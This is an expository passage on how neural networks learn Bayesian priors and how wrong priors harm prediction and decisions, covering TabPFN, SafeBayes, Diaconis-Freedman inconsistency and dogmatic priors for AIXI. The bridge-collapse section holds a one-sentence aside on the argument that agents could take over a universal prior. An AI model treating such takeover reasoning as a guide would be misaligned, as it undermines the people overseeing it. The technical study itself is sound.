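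The trained networks made forecasts almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones and, in the bandit tasks, earned nearly the same rewards as the optimal strategy. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of a Bayesian forecaster. To forecast coin tosses, a Bayesian forecaster needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. The team trained a second network to translate a recurrent network's state into those counts, and forecasts made from the translated state were almost unchanged. Translating the counts into the network's state sometimes worked less well, probably because the recurrent networks store more than they need, such as the order of the tosses, which doesn't affect the Bayesian forecast. This is good evidence that the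 networks track the quantities that Bayes' rule requires, at least in small tasks. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in harder problems the network may lack the capacity for the Bayesian solution, or training may fail to find it.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues turned the proof into a practical method. Exact Bayesian forecasts are usually too expensive to compute, because they require a sum over every hypothesis. A prior-data fitted network, or PFN, learns to produce them directly from simulated examples. Its designer only has to write a program that draws tasks from the chosen prior. Training repeats four steps:

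1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior, such as a random curve.
2. Use it to generate a small data set of inputs and labels.
3. Hide some of the labels, and have the network forecast them from the rest of the data set.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the log loss on the hidden labels.

After many such rounds, the designer fixes the weights. To analyse a real data set, the user gives the network the labelled cases and a new, unlabelled one, and the network predicts the new case's label in a single pass. Because the weights stay fixed, the network learns about the real data only from its input. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, but without the usual position markers, so the order of the cases makes no difference. For numerical labels, it outputs a probability for each of many small ranges.

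Müller and colleagues first used a Gaussian process, a prior over smooth curves whose exact forecasts are easy to compute. The network's averages and confidence intervals nearly matched the exact ones, and training on more simulated data sets brought them closer. The team then made the smoothness and scale of the curves unknown, so exact forecasts were no longer available. The network achieved a lower log loss than two standard approximations. It was over 200 times faster than the one that picks a single best-fitting set of curve settings, much as empirical Bayes does, and at least 1,000 times faster than the one based on random sampling.

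These early tests used small problems, and some of the reference approximations were worse than the network itself. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a harder test by generating realistic tables of inputs and producing the labels with small random neural networks. They computed a reference answer for each task by running 24 long chains of random sampling. The reference was still slightly better than the PFN. The gap was largest for table sizes that were rare in training. The network did worst on small tables when all sizes were equally common in training, and on large tables when small ones were more common.

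More training does not remove all of the error. When Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks independently on the same prior, the error due to limited training data shrank roughly in proportion to the number of simulated data sets, but the networks still disagreed about some real cases. Beyond about 10,000 training data sets, the share of cases on which two networks predicted different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture, and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. The networks disagreed mostly on a few inputs, which were probably rare under the prior and so contributed little to the training loss. Disagreement understates the total error, because networks can agree and all be wrong.

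### TabPFN and its successors

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025). It predicts one column of a table from the others, for example whether a patient has a disease from age, weight and blood tests. Its prior is a program that generates artificial tables. For each table, the program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, feeds random noise in at the top, and passes the values along the arrows. Each arrow applies a random function, which may be a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise. The program then picks some points in the diagram as columns and another as the target. It can also distort or delete values so that the network learns to cope with messy data. Training used about 100 million such tables and took two weeks on eight graphics cards.

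For the main test, Hollmann and colleagues used 29 real classification data sets and 28 with numerical targets, all with at most 10,000 rows and 500 input columns. They split each data set ten times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. The competing methods included CatBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each method could spend up to four hours tuning its settings. On each data set, the best result of any method scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

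| Test | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Numerical targets, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Numerical targets, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

On classification, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest competitors that had four hours of tuning, though CatBoost still won on some data sets. The scores are relative to the other methods, so they don't translate directly into percentage points of accuracy. Because TabPFN was trained entirely on artificial tables, the result suggests that its prior gives considerable weight to patterns that occur in real ones.

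Later versions handle much larger tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report from TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, gives a limit of one million rows and 6,000 columns. By the company's own figures, the strongest version ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena, a collection of 51 data sets, and won 57% of its comparisons with the best rival network of this type and 96% of those with the best conventional method. Results also vary by field, and *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that conventional methods do equally well on medical data.

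Designers have chosen quite different priors, each of which builds in different assumptions about which patterns are common in real data. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, the original TabPFN of 2023 learned from a mixture of causal diagrams and random neural networks, while the 2025 version used causal diagrams alone. A variant called Real-TabPFN continued training on real tables, and the rival TabICLv2 added tables generated by decision trees.

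### When the training tasks are few

PFN designers can generate as many tasks as they like. When the number of training tasks is limited, the proof implies that the optimal forecaster gives zero prior weight to every task outside the training set. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks behave this way.

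Each of their tasks was a list of eight hidden numbers, $w$. The network received up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs $x$ and an output $y$ equal to $w \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and had to predict the output for new inputs. The researchers drew $M$ lists from a bell curve and trained the network on those lists only, with fresh examples each time. They compared it with two exact Bayesian estimators. One has a prior that gives the $M$ training tasks equal weight and every other task none. It estimates $w$ by a weighted average of the training lists,

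$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Bigr).$$

The other estimator, ridge regression, uses the whole bell curve as its prior. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far and $y$ holds their outputs, its estimate is

$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

The two estimators differ even when each task has one number to learn instead of eight. If the training tasks are lines with slopes 0 and 2, and a new line has slope 0.7, the estimator limited to the training tasks settles on 0, the closer of the two slopes, however many points it sees. Ridge regression approaches 0.7 as it sees more points.

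With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the estimator limited to those tasks and did poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than that estimator did. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks made the network rely more on those tasks alone. Above the threshold, more examples brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost optimally.

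This does not contradict the proof, because the estimator limited to the training tasks still had the lowest possible training loss. The network generalized better because it did not fully minimize that loss. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for four times as long and its threshold did not move, which suggests that the cause was not short training. They also tested whether the network merely blurs tasks it cannot store exactly, by replacing each training task in the narrow prior with a small bell curve of the best possible width. The network still did better on new tasks than the estimator using this smoothed prior.

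The network's inductive bias therefore helps determine the prior it learns. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold, and making a small network larger raised it. The architecture and training procedure act as a hyperprior here, although nobody chose them for that purpose.

The new tasks in this experiment came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues instead drew tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, networks trained on enough tasks learned the best estimator for that distribution. The experiment shows that a network can learn the distribution of its training tasks from a finite sample. It is much weaker evidence about how a network handles tasks from a different distribution.

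### Language models

Large language models can also learn a task from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. Given a few English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate a new English word, although its weights do not change. One proposed explanation is that training on text teaches the model a prior over tasks, and the examples in the prompt then raise the probability of the tasks that fit them. On this account, learning to predict the next word across a wide range of documents is a form of meta-learning.

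Experiments with smaller transformers show that the mechanism is possible. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a ten-layer transformer approximated the Bayesian answer when tasks came from several clusters, but the approximation got worse as the number of clusters or inputs grew. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (2025), Reuter, Rudner and colleagues trained transformers to output the posterior over a statistical model's parameters as well as forecasts. On real data, samples from these posteriors were similar in quality to those from standard methods.

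The explanation is harder to test on a language model itself. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide a large body of text into tasks or to measure how diverse those tasks are. Without that, researchers cannot compute the Bayesian answer and compare it with the model's. The people who assemble the training text also choose documents rather than tasks, so they have less control over the resulting prior than the designer of a PFN does, and they know less about what it contains.

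### Tasks outside the training distribution

Hülskamp and colleagues trace a PFN's errors on real data to three sources. Context error remains even with exact Bayesian inference, because a small data set rarely determines which hypothesis is true. Amortization error is the difference between the network's answer and the Bayesian answer for its training tasks, and better training can reduce it. Prior error comes from differences between the training tasks and real ones. Training longer on the same tasks doesn't correct prior error, and Hülskamp and colleagues say that measuring it for PFNs is an open problem. Putting too much weight on tasks that seldom occur isn't always harmful, but it matters if the network performs poorly on the tasks that do occur.

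A generator can cover each feature separately and still leave a gap in how it combines them. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, found that common PFN priors link the distribution of the inputs to the rule that produces the labels. For example, a generator might make two kinds of medical table, one in which most patients are young and risk rises with age, and another in which most are old and risk falls with age. If a real table contains old patients whose risk rises with age, their ages favour the second kind of table and their outcomes favour the first. If the ages are the stronger evidence, the network will forecast falling risk even though the outcomes show it rising. Kobialka and colleagues show that when the truth lies outside the prior, such a link can improve the fit to the inputs at the expense of the fit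 to the labels. A generator that varied ages and risk rules independently would have covered this case.

A designer can also build in an assumption about a quantity they never considered. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) examines networks that estimate the effect of a treatment. The simulated data used to train them imply a prior for that effect, and a mismatch between this prior and reality can bias the estimate. For example, doctors may give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, which makes the drug look harmful. A network trained on simulated tables that rarely contained this pattern would tend to attribute the patients' poor outcomes to the drug.

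The network's stated confidence may not reveal these errors. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as "ambiguity-neutral", meaning that they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. The network trained on fair coins forecasts 0.5 after ten heads just as firmly as after a mixed sequence. Comparing several networks can help, since Hülskamp and colleagues found that networks disagreed more on data sets outside the prior. But networks trained only on fair coins would all give the same wrong answer after ten heads, because their training covered such runs and taught them to forecast 0.5.

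The clearest practical example is grouped data, where a model must predict outcomes for a hospital or country absent from its training rows. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks of this type with eight conventional methods on 142 data sets. The networks did very well on small tables and on tables whose test rows were a random sample of the whole. They did worse than decision trees and conventional neural networks on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, so they had little incentive to find this weakness. A prior that always draws the known and unknown rows of a table in the same way would help explain the result, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the next hospital differs from the earlier ones.

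For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed its generator to produce more realistic grouped tables, in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The new model improved on grouped data and matched the best conventional methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows, although combinations of tuned neural networks kept the lead when larger tables were included. The company also enlarged the network and changed how it encodes values, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new prior alone. The network learned its prior from tasks the designers chose, so a kind of task they had neglected became a gap in that prior. They could fill the gap because a benchmark had exposed it, but there may be others that no benchmark yet tests.

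## What does a wrong prior do to predictions?

The harm a wrong prior can do depends largely on whether it gives the true hypothesis any probability. If it does, the total extra log loss it can cause is limited, however long the learner goes on predicting; otherwise the extra loss can grow without bound. But a learner with low log loss can still make bad decisions or draw false conclusions about things it can't observe.

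### When the truth has some weight

Suppose that one of the learner's hypotheses, $h^*$, is true and has prior weight $w$. The probability that the learner gives to a whole sequence of observations $x$ is an average over its hypotheses. As with a universal prior, the average is at least as large as any one of its terms, including the one for $h^*$:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(x \mid h) \;\ge\; w\,P(x \mid h^*).$$

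Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln P(x) \;\le\; -\ln P(x \mid h^*) + \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the learner's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the forecasts made along the way. The first term on the right is the loss of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. The wrong prior therefore adds at most $\ln(1/w)$ to the total loss, however long the sequence. This is 4.6 nats for a weight of 1% and 13.8 nats for a weight of one in a million. (A nat is the unit of log loss for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The bound holds for any prior and any number of hypotheses.

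Suppose a learner gives 1% prior probability to a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads and 99% to a fair coin, and the coin is in fact biased. Forecasting 0.5 gives an average log loss 0.37 nats per toss higher than forecasting 0.9. The learner's total excess loss can't exceed 4.6 nats, which it would reach in about 12 tosses if it kept forecasting 0.5, so it must start to forecast well around then. If its prior on the biased coin were one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller, it would need about 37 tosses, or three times as many.

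A similar limit applies to the number of mistakes when every hypothesis gives definite answers. Suppose the learner always gives the answer favoured by most of the remaining weight. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of that weight, and the true hypothesis survives. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the learner therefore makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes, which is six for a weight of 1% and 19 for one in a million. For Solomonoff's universal prior, the limit is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that this limit guarantees nothing about a sequence with fewer digits than the program has bits.

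### When the errors come, and what they cost

The bound limits the total extra loss but not when it occurs. Suppose a learner forecasts whether a bridge will hold, and gives 99% to the hypothesis that it can carry any lorry and 1% to the true hypothesis, that it fails above ten tonnes. For 1,000 days only lighter lorries cross. Both hypotheses predict that the bridge will hold, so the learner incurs no loss and the odds stay at 99 to 1. Then a heavier lorry arrives, the learner gives a 99% chance that the bridge will hold, and it collapses. This single forecast incurs an extra log loss of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, which is all the bound allows.

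A long record of good forecasts is therefore reassuring only about cases like the ones in the record. Averaged over 1,000 cases, 4.6 nats is less than 0.005 per case, so a case picked at random from the thousand will rarely be a bad one. But nobody picked the heavy lorry at random. (The argument that agents could take over a universal prior depends on this freedom in when the errors come.)

Log loss also doesn't reflect the stakes. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens loses 4.6 nats, whether the event is a bridge collapse or the result of a coin toss. A single error of that size could kill people, while the same total loss spread over a dozen coin tosses would be trivial. A more cautious predictor might abstain when its hypotheses disagree or consult several priors, but to prevent the collapse it would have to let a hypothesis with only 1% probability affect its decision.

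### When the truth has no weight

If no hypothesis is true, the learner can still compare the ones it has. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution $P^*$. Each observation changes the log odds between hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$ by $\ln P(x \mid h_1) - \ln P(x \mid h_2)$. The average of this change is the difference between the two KL divergences from the truth, so after $n$ observations the odds are roughly

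$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} \approx \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\, \exp\Bigl(n\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|h_2) - \mathrm{KL}(P^*\|h_1)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The hypothesis with the smallest divergence eventually gets nearly all the posterior weight, even if its prior was small. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this result. Berk also showed that the posterior need not converge when several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence, as 0.2 and 0.8 do for the fair coin when no other values are allowed. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger sets of hypotheses, under conditions on the prior and on the size of the set.

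The best single hypothesis may forecast worse than a mixture of bad ones. Suppose a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and the learner allows only 0.5 and 0.9, with equal prior weights. The divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.7\,\|\,0.5) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.082,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(0.7\,\|\,0.9) = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.154.$$

The values 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from 0.7, but 0.9 has the larger divergence because it gives tails a probability of only 0.1, while tails come up 30% of the time. The posterior therefore concentrates on 0.5. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds in favour of 0.5 are about 1,260 to 1.

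Before the first toss, the learner correctly forecasts a 0.7 probability of heads, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. The forecast gets worse with more data, falling to 0.63 after seven heads in ten tosses and to 0.51 after 35 in 50. Bayes' rule doesn't preserve the even mixture because the weights represent uncertainty about which one hypothesis holds for every toss. To keep forecasting 0.7, the learner would need another hypothesis, for example that someone picks one of the two coins at random before each toss.

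The derivation of the $\ln(1/w)$ bound does not assume that $h^*$ is true, so the bound also applies to the best available hypothesis. The learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of the 0.5 hypothesis by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. But when the true chance is 0.7, a constant forecast of 0.5 loses on average 0.082 nats more per toss than a forecast of 0.7. Over 1,000 tosses the difference is about 82 nats, and it keeps growing with more tosses.

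The learner can also take a long time to settle on its best hypothesis. After 100 tosses of the 0.7 coin, there is still about a 22% chance that the learner favors 0.9, and after 1,000 tosses the chance is about 1%. If the coin were fair, the chance after 100 tosses would be less than one in a million.

### A regression in which Bayesian prediction fails

This delay can be much longer when there are many hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, describes a simple regression in which the learner forecasts badly for a long time, even though its hypotheses include the right formula.

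In the main experiment, the learner predicts a number $y$ from up to 50 inputs. It averages over models that use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two and so on up to all 50. The true value of $y$ is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The learner's only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. A coin toss decides whether each case is easy or hard. In an easy case, all the inputs and $y$ are zero. In a hard case, the inputs vary and the noise has a variance of 1/20. For comparison, Grünwald and van Ommen ran a version without easy cases in which the noise always had a variance of 1/40, the average in the first version.

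Bayesian prediction did very well in the comparison version. Adding the easy cases made the posterior favour models with far too many inputs, even though those cases lie exactly on the right line. Over the first 100 observations, the expected squared error was about three times that of the best model, and the learner also underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. This suggests that it might never recover with an unlimited number, though the experiment can't prove that. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved such a permanent failure for a more artificial problem.

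A likely cause is that a model with many inputs can fit the noise in the hard cases. The remaining errors are then smaller, so the learner infers that there is little noise. This low estimate improves the fit to every easy case, since those have no noise, which gives an advantage to models that fit the noise in the hard cases.

The failure appears in the squared error, while log loss remains good. In the 0.7 coin example, an even mixture of two wrong hypotheses gave the right forecast. Similarly, in the regression, a mixture of bad models can give a better probability distribution for $y$ than any single model. The mixture then scores well on log loss even though its average prediction of $y$ is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen chose the conditions to make Bayesian prediction fail, and they say researchers still need to find out whether real data produce similar failures. The experiment does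 show that if the likelihood is wrong, Bayesian prediction can fail even when the right formula is among the hypotheses.

### Tempering the likelihood

Their repair is to give the data less influence. The learner raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which produces what statisticians call a tempered posterior:

$$P_\eta(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h).$$

This is Bayes' rule when $\eta = 1$, and the prior never changes when $\eta = 0$. For independent observations, $\eta = 0.5$ counts each one as half an observation. The earlier learner, which gave equal prior weight to a fair coin and a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, would then assign 81% to the biased coin after five heads, instead of 95%.

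The difficulty is choosing $\eta$. A natural idea is to pick the value that makes the data most probable, as empirical Bayes would, but this failed badly in the regression. It favours values that let the learner profit from mixing bad models. The method that Grünwald and van Ommen propose, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and picks the $\eta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_h P_\eta(h \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\,\bigl[-\ln P(x_i \mid h)\bigr].$$

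This is the learner's expected total log loss if it drew one hypothesis at random from the tempered posterior before each observation and predicted with that hypothesis alone. An even mixture of 0.5 and 0.9 gives the ideal forecast for the 0.7 coin, but a hypothesis drawn at random from the two loses an average of 0.118 nats per toss more than the ideal, so the mixture scores badly. If the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses with nearly the same forecast, the score is close to ordinary log loss and there is little reason to lower $\eta$.

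SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy in the regression with easy cases as in the comparison version. That is as good as one could expect, since half the observations carried almost no information. In the comparison version, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes because it learned more cautiously than necessary.

SafeBayes has other drawbacks. It requires computing a posterior after every observation for each candidate $\eta$. The main experiment tried 25 values, which is easy for linear regression but would take a lot of computation for a model that needs slow random sampling. The user also has to decide what the forecasts are for. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes is fine for log loss and recommend SafeBayes for squared error and for judging one's own accuracy. Of two versions of SafeBayes, the one that predicted $y$ more accurately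 overestimated its own errors, while the other estimated its errors better. The theoretical guarantee requires a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same outcome, and ordinary regression has no such limit. The guarantee also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one.

Tempering doesn't supply a missing hypothesis either. With $\eta = 0.5$, the learner facing the 0.7 coin still ends up at 0.5, but half as fast. But tempering can help when the prior is wrong and the likelihood is right. In a further experiment, where the noise was as the learner assumed but the true coefficients were much smaller than its prior implied, SafeBayes predicted more accurately than standard Bayes. Bervoets, Faure and Renou also study learning in Berk's setting, where none of the hypotheses has to be true, and identify a way that a lone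 learner can benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

### Priors over infinitely many hypotheses

In the regression the likelihood was wrong, but a prior can also prevent learning when the likelihood is right, if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. A uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads gives every exact value, such as 0.7, a probability of zero. The learner still learns the chance of heads, because the prior gives positive weight to every interval around it. This condition is enough for a coin or an ordinary die, but *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) shows that it is not enough for a die with infinitely many sides, which can produce any positive whole number.

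In 1963, Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, but whose posterior becomes certain of a different distribution as data accumulate. This can happen because two distributions count as neighbours if they give similar probabilities to each number up to some limit, even if they differ enormously on larger numbers. For example, a hypothesis could match the truth almost perfectly up to 100 and give almost no probability to anything above it. The first few large numbers would rule it out. If nearly all the weight near the truth belongs to such hypotheses, a hypothesis that is wrong everywhere but allows for large numbers can come to dominate the posterior. Theorems that guarantee learning typically require the prior to give weight to hypotheses with a small KL divergence from the truth, which excludes this case.

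This does not contradict Joseph Doob's 1948 theorem that a Bayesian learner will find the truth with probability 1, because that probability is calculated under the learner's own prior. The theorem allows failures on any set of hypotheses to which the prior assigns probability 0. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, argues that the guarantee is fully satisfactory if the truth is drawn from the prior. If a statistician chose the prior for convenience, it matters which truths the guarantee leaves out. Diaconis and Freedman report that, in a topological sense of "most", most combinations of prior and truth on the infinite die lead to failure.

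They say Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior, so they give an example with priors that practising statisticians had suggested. The task is to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have an unknown symmetric distribution. The prior for the quantity is a bell curve. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, centred on the Cauchy curve, which has one peak and heavy tails. If the true errors have a certain distribution with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never converges to the right value. With many measurements, it is too high by a fixed amount about half the time and too low by the same amount the other half. The ordinary average and the median of the measurements would both converge to the right value.

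Berk's result explains the behaviour. When all the measurements differ, the estimate is essentially the same as if the learner had assumed Cauchy errors, even though the prior looks flexible. Two wrong values then fit equally well, and the choice between them depends on chance. The estimate converges if the density of the true errors rises steadily to one peak and then falls, so the failure requires fairly unusual measurements.

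Small changes to a prior can matter too. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies a learner that predicts a number from a long list of yes-or-no facts about a person. The prior mixes models that use only the first fact, the first two, and so on. If each model has a bell-curve prior, the learner finds the right function whatever it is. If each has a flat prior, which may look safer because it seems to assume less, "inconsistency is the rule", meaning that the learner usually fails to find the right function.

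On the infinite die, a learner can hold any opinions about the probabilities of finitely many numbers and still complete the prior so that learning is guaranteed. The risk comes from the part of the prior that nobody thought about. All these results concern unlimited data, so we can't use them to work out how large the error will be after a few hundred observations.

### Acting on a wrong prior

Unlike a forecaster, an agent that makes choices affects which data it gets, so an early error can lead to others. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask how much reward an agent loses in this way. They note that a tiny prior weight on the truth, called a "grain of truth", is enough for an agent with a very long time to learn. But a news site may get only a few chances to recommend an article before the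 reader leaves.

Their main example is Thompson sampling, a common method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. At each step the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Let $P$ be the distribution from which tasks really come and $P'$ the prior that the agent uses. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If 5% of coins are biased and the agent assumes 1%, the distance is 0.04. Over $H$ steps, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

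$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the average payoffs of two actions. For ten recommendations, a distance of 0.01 and payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. For 100 recommendations the formula gives 200, which is more than the agent could earn in total, so it guarantees nothing.

The $H^2$ in the bound comes from multiplying two factors of $H$. At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's action with probability at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$, so the probability of at least one change in $H$ steps is at most $2H\,\mathrm{TV}$. After the first change, the agent sees different data and could lose up to $B$ on every step, for a total of at most $HB$. Multiplying this loss by the probability of a change gives the bound, $2H^2B\,\mathrm{TV}$. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is about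 a quarter of the bound, which shows that the $H^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Their construction has many more actions than steps, so an agent with only a few options may do much better.

To keep the bound the same when the number of steps per task doubles, an agent must learn its prior accurately enough to reduce the distance to a quarter of its previous value. In the settings that Simchowitz and colleagues analyse, the number of earlier tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so the agent would need 16 times as many.

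In one simulation, an agent had ten steps to choose among six options, divided into two groups of three with closely related payoffs. An agent that learned only each option's average payoff from earlier tasks soon beat one with a fixed, wrong prior, but its performance levelled off well below that of an agent with the correct prior. An agent that also learned how the payoffs were related came close to the correct prior's performance after exploring for 5,000 tasks. Knowing the relationships helps because a result from one option is then evidence about the other two in its group. A learned prior can therefore be right about each option separately and still cause avoidable losses if it misses how their payoffs are related.

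### Dogmatic priors

In some cases the agent never collects the evidence that would correct its prior. Suppose it can play two slot machines. The left one pays an average of 0.3 per play and the right one 0.9. The agent assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that touching the right machine would break both machines forever, and 1% to the hypothesis that the right machine is safe. It expects at most 0.01 per play from the right machine, so it plays the left one. Both hypotheses predict the same payoffs from the left machine, so playing it never changes these probabilities.

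Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen even with a universal prior. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives positive weight to every computable environment and chooses actions to maximize its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any universal mixture of environments $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The dogmatic prior is

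$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, because $\xi$ gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 < \varepsilon.$$

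The agent therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that expects 0.02 from following $\pi$ will never try an alternative that would earn it 1.

This is compatible with the $\ln(1/w)$ bound, because AIXI does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes, and the bound applies only to those predictions. For pure prediction, changing the universal computer behind the prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee, since the choice of universal computer can determine everything it does.

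They built this prior to fail, and the theorem gives no reason to expect an ordinary prior to be so extreme. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to sets of environments that don't contain the mixture. In a less extreme case, an agent that learned its prior from tasks where unfamiliar actions usually ended badly might avoid them in a new task where they would be safe.

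According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate the problem. In the slot-machine example, the agent would occasionally sample the hypothesis that the right machine is safe, try it and discover the higher payoff. But if touching that machine really did break both, the agent would lose all its future rewards. It can't find out which hypothesis is true without taking that risk, so whether it should explore depends on the prior, which may be wrong.

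### Good forecasts, wrong hidden quantities

A learner can also forecast well and still be wrong about what it most needs to know. For example, the learner misled by an assistant who reports only heads assigns a probability of about 0.9 to the next report being heads. Its forecasts are good because every report is heads, but the coin itself may be fair.

Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that this problem is common whenever the quantity of interest is latent, meaning it never appears in the data. Examples are the effect of an untried policy and the preferences behind a person's choices. If the model is correct, then under some technical conditions, maximizing predictive accuracy on enough data also recovers the latent quantities. A learner with a misspecified model may instead set them to whatever values make its predictions accurate.

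Steinhardt's simplest case is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose $y = x^2$ and the data cover $x$ from 0 to 1. The best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 0.17 in that range, but at $x = 3$ it predicts 2.8 when the true value is 9. Data from 2 to 3 would have given a slope of 5. Neither slope is the true one, because a curve has no single slope. More data from the same range wouldn't help, so this error is different from overfitting, in which a learner with too little data mistakes noise for a pattern.

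In another of his examples, a model infers how much people like different drinks from what they buy at a shop, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose everyone strongly prefers cold drinks on warm days and hot drinks on cool ones, and half the days are warm. People then buy each kind half the time, so the model correctly forecasts an even split but wrongly infers that people are indifferent. Or suppose that tourists visit the shop only in summer. The model may infer that tourists like cold drinks more than other people do. This improves its forecasts for the shop, but it would mislead anyone who opened a café for tourists at a ski resort.

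Steinhardt is mainly concerned with AI systems that infer what people want from what they do, for example by watching an expert driver. The hidden quantity is then people's values, and the system will use its estimate of them in situations unlike those it learned from. If the system predicts the driver's actions well on ordinary roads, that is only weak evidence that it has inferred the driver's values correctly.

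One commenter on the post objects that a capable enough system would try other kinds of curve and quickly find that a parabola fits better. That is true when the data are enough to identify the curve, but it doesn't help with the drinks if nobody recorded the temperature, because a model that adds random daily moods could fit the purchases just as well. Another commenter blames limited data rather than misspecification, because even a correct model can fail when there are too few data. Both causes are real, but they need different remedies. More sales records of the same kind would correct a chance error in the estimated share of cold drinks, but not the false conclusion about people's preferences.

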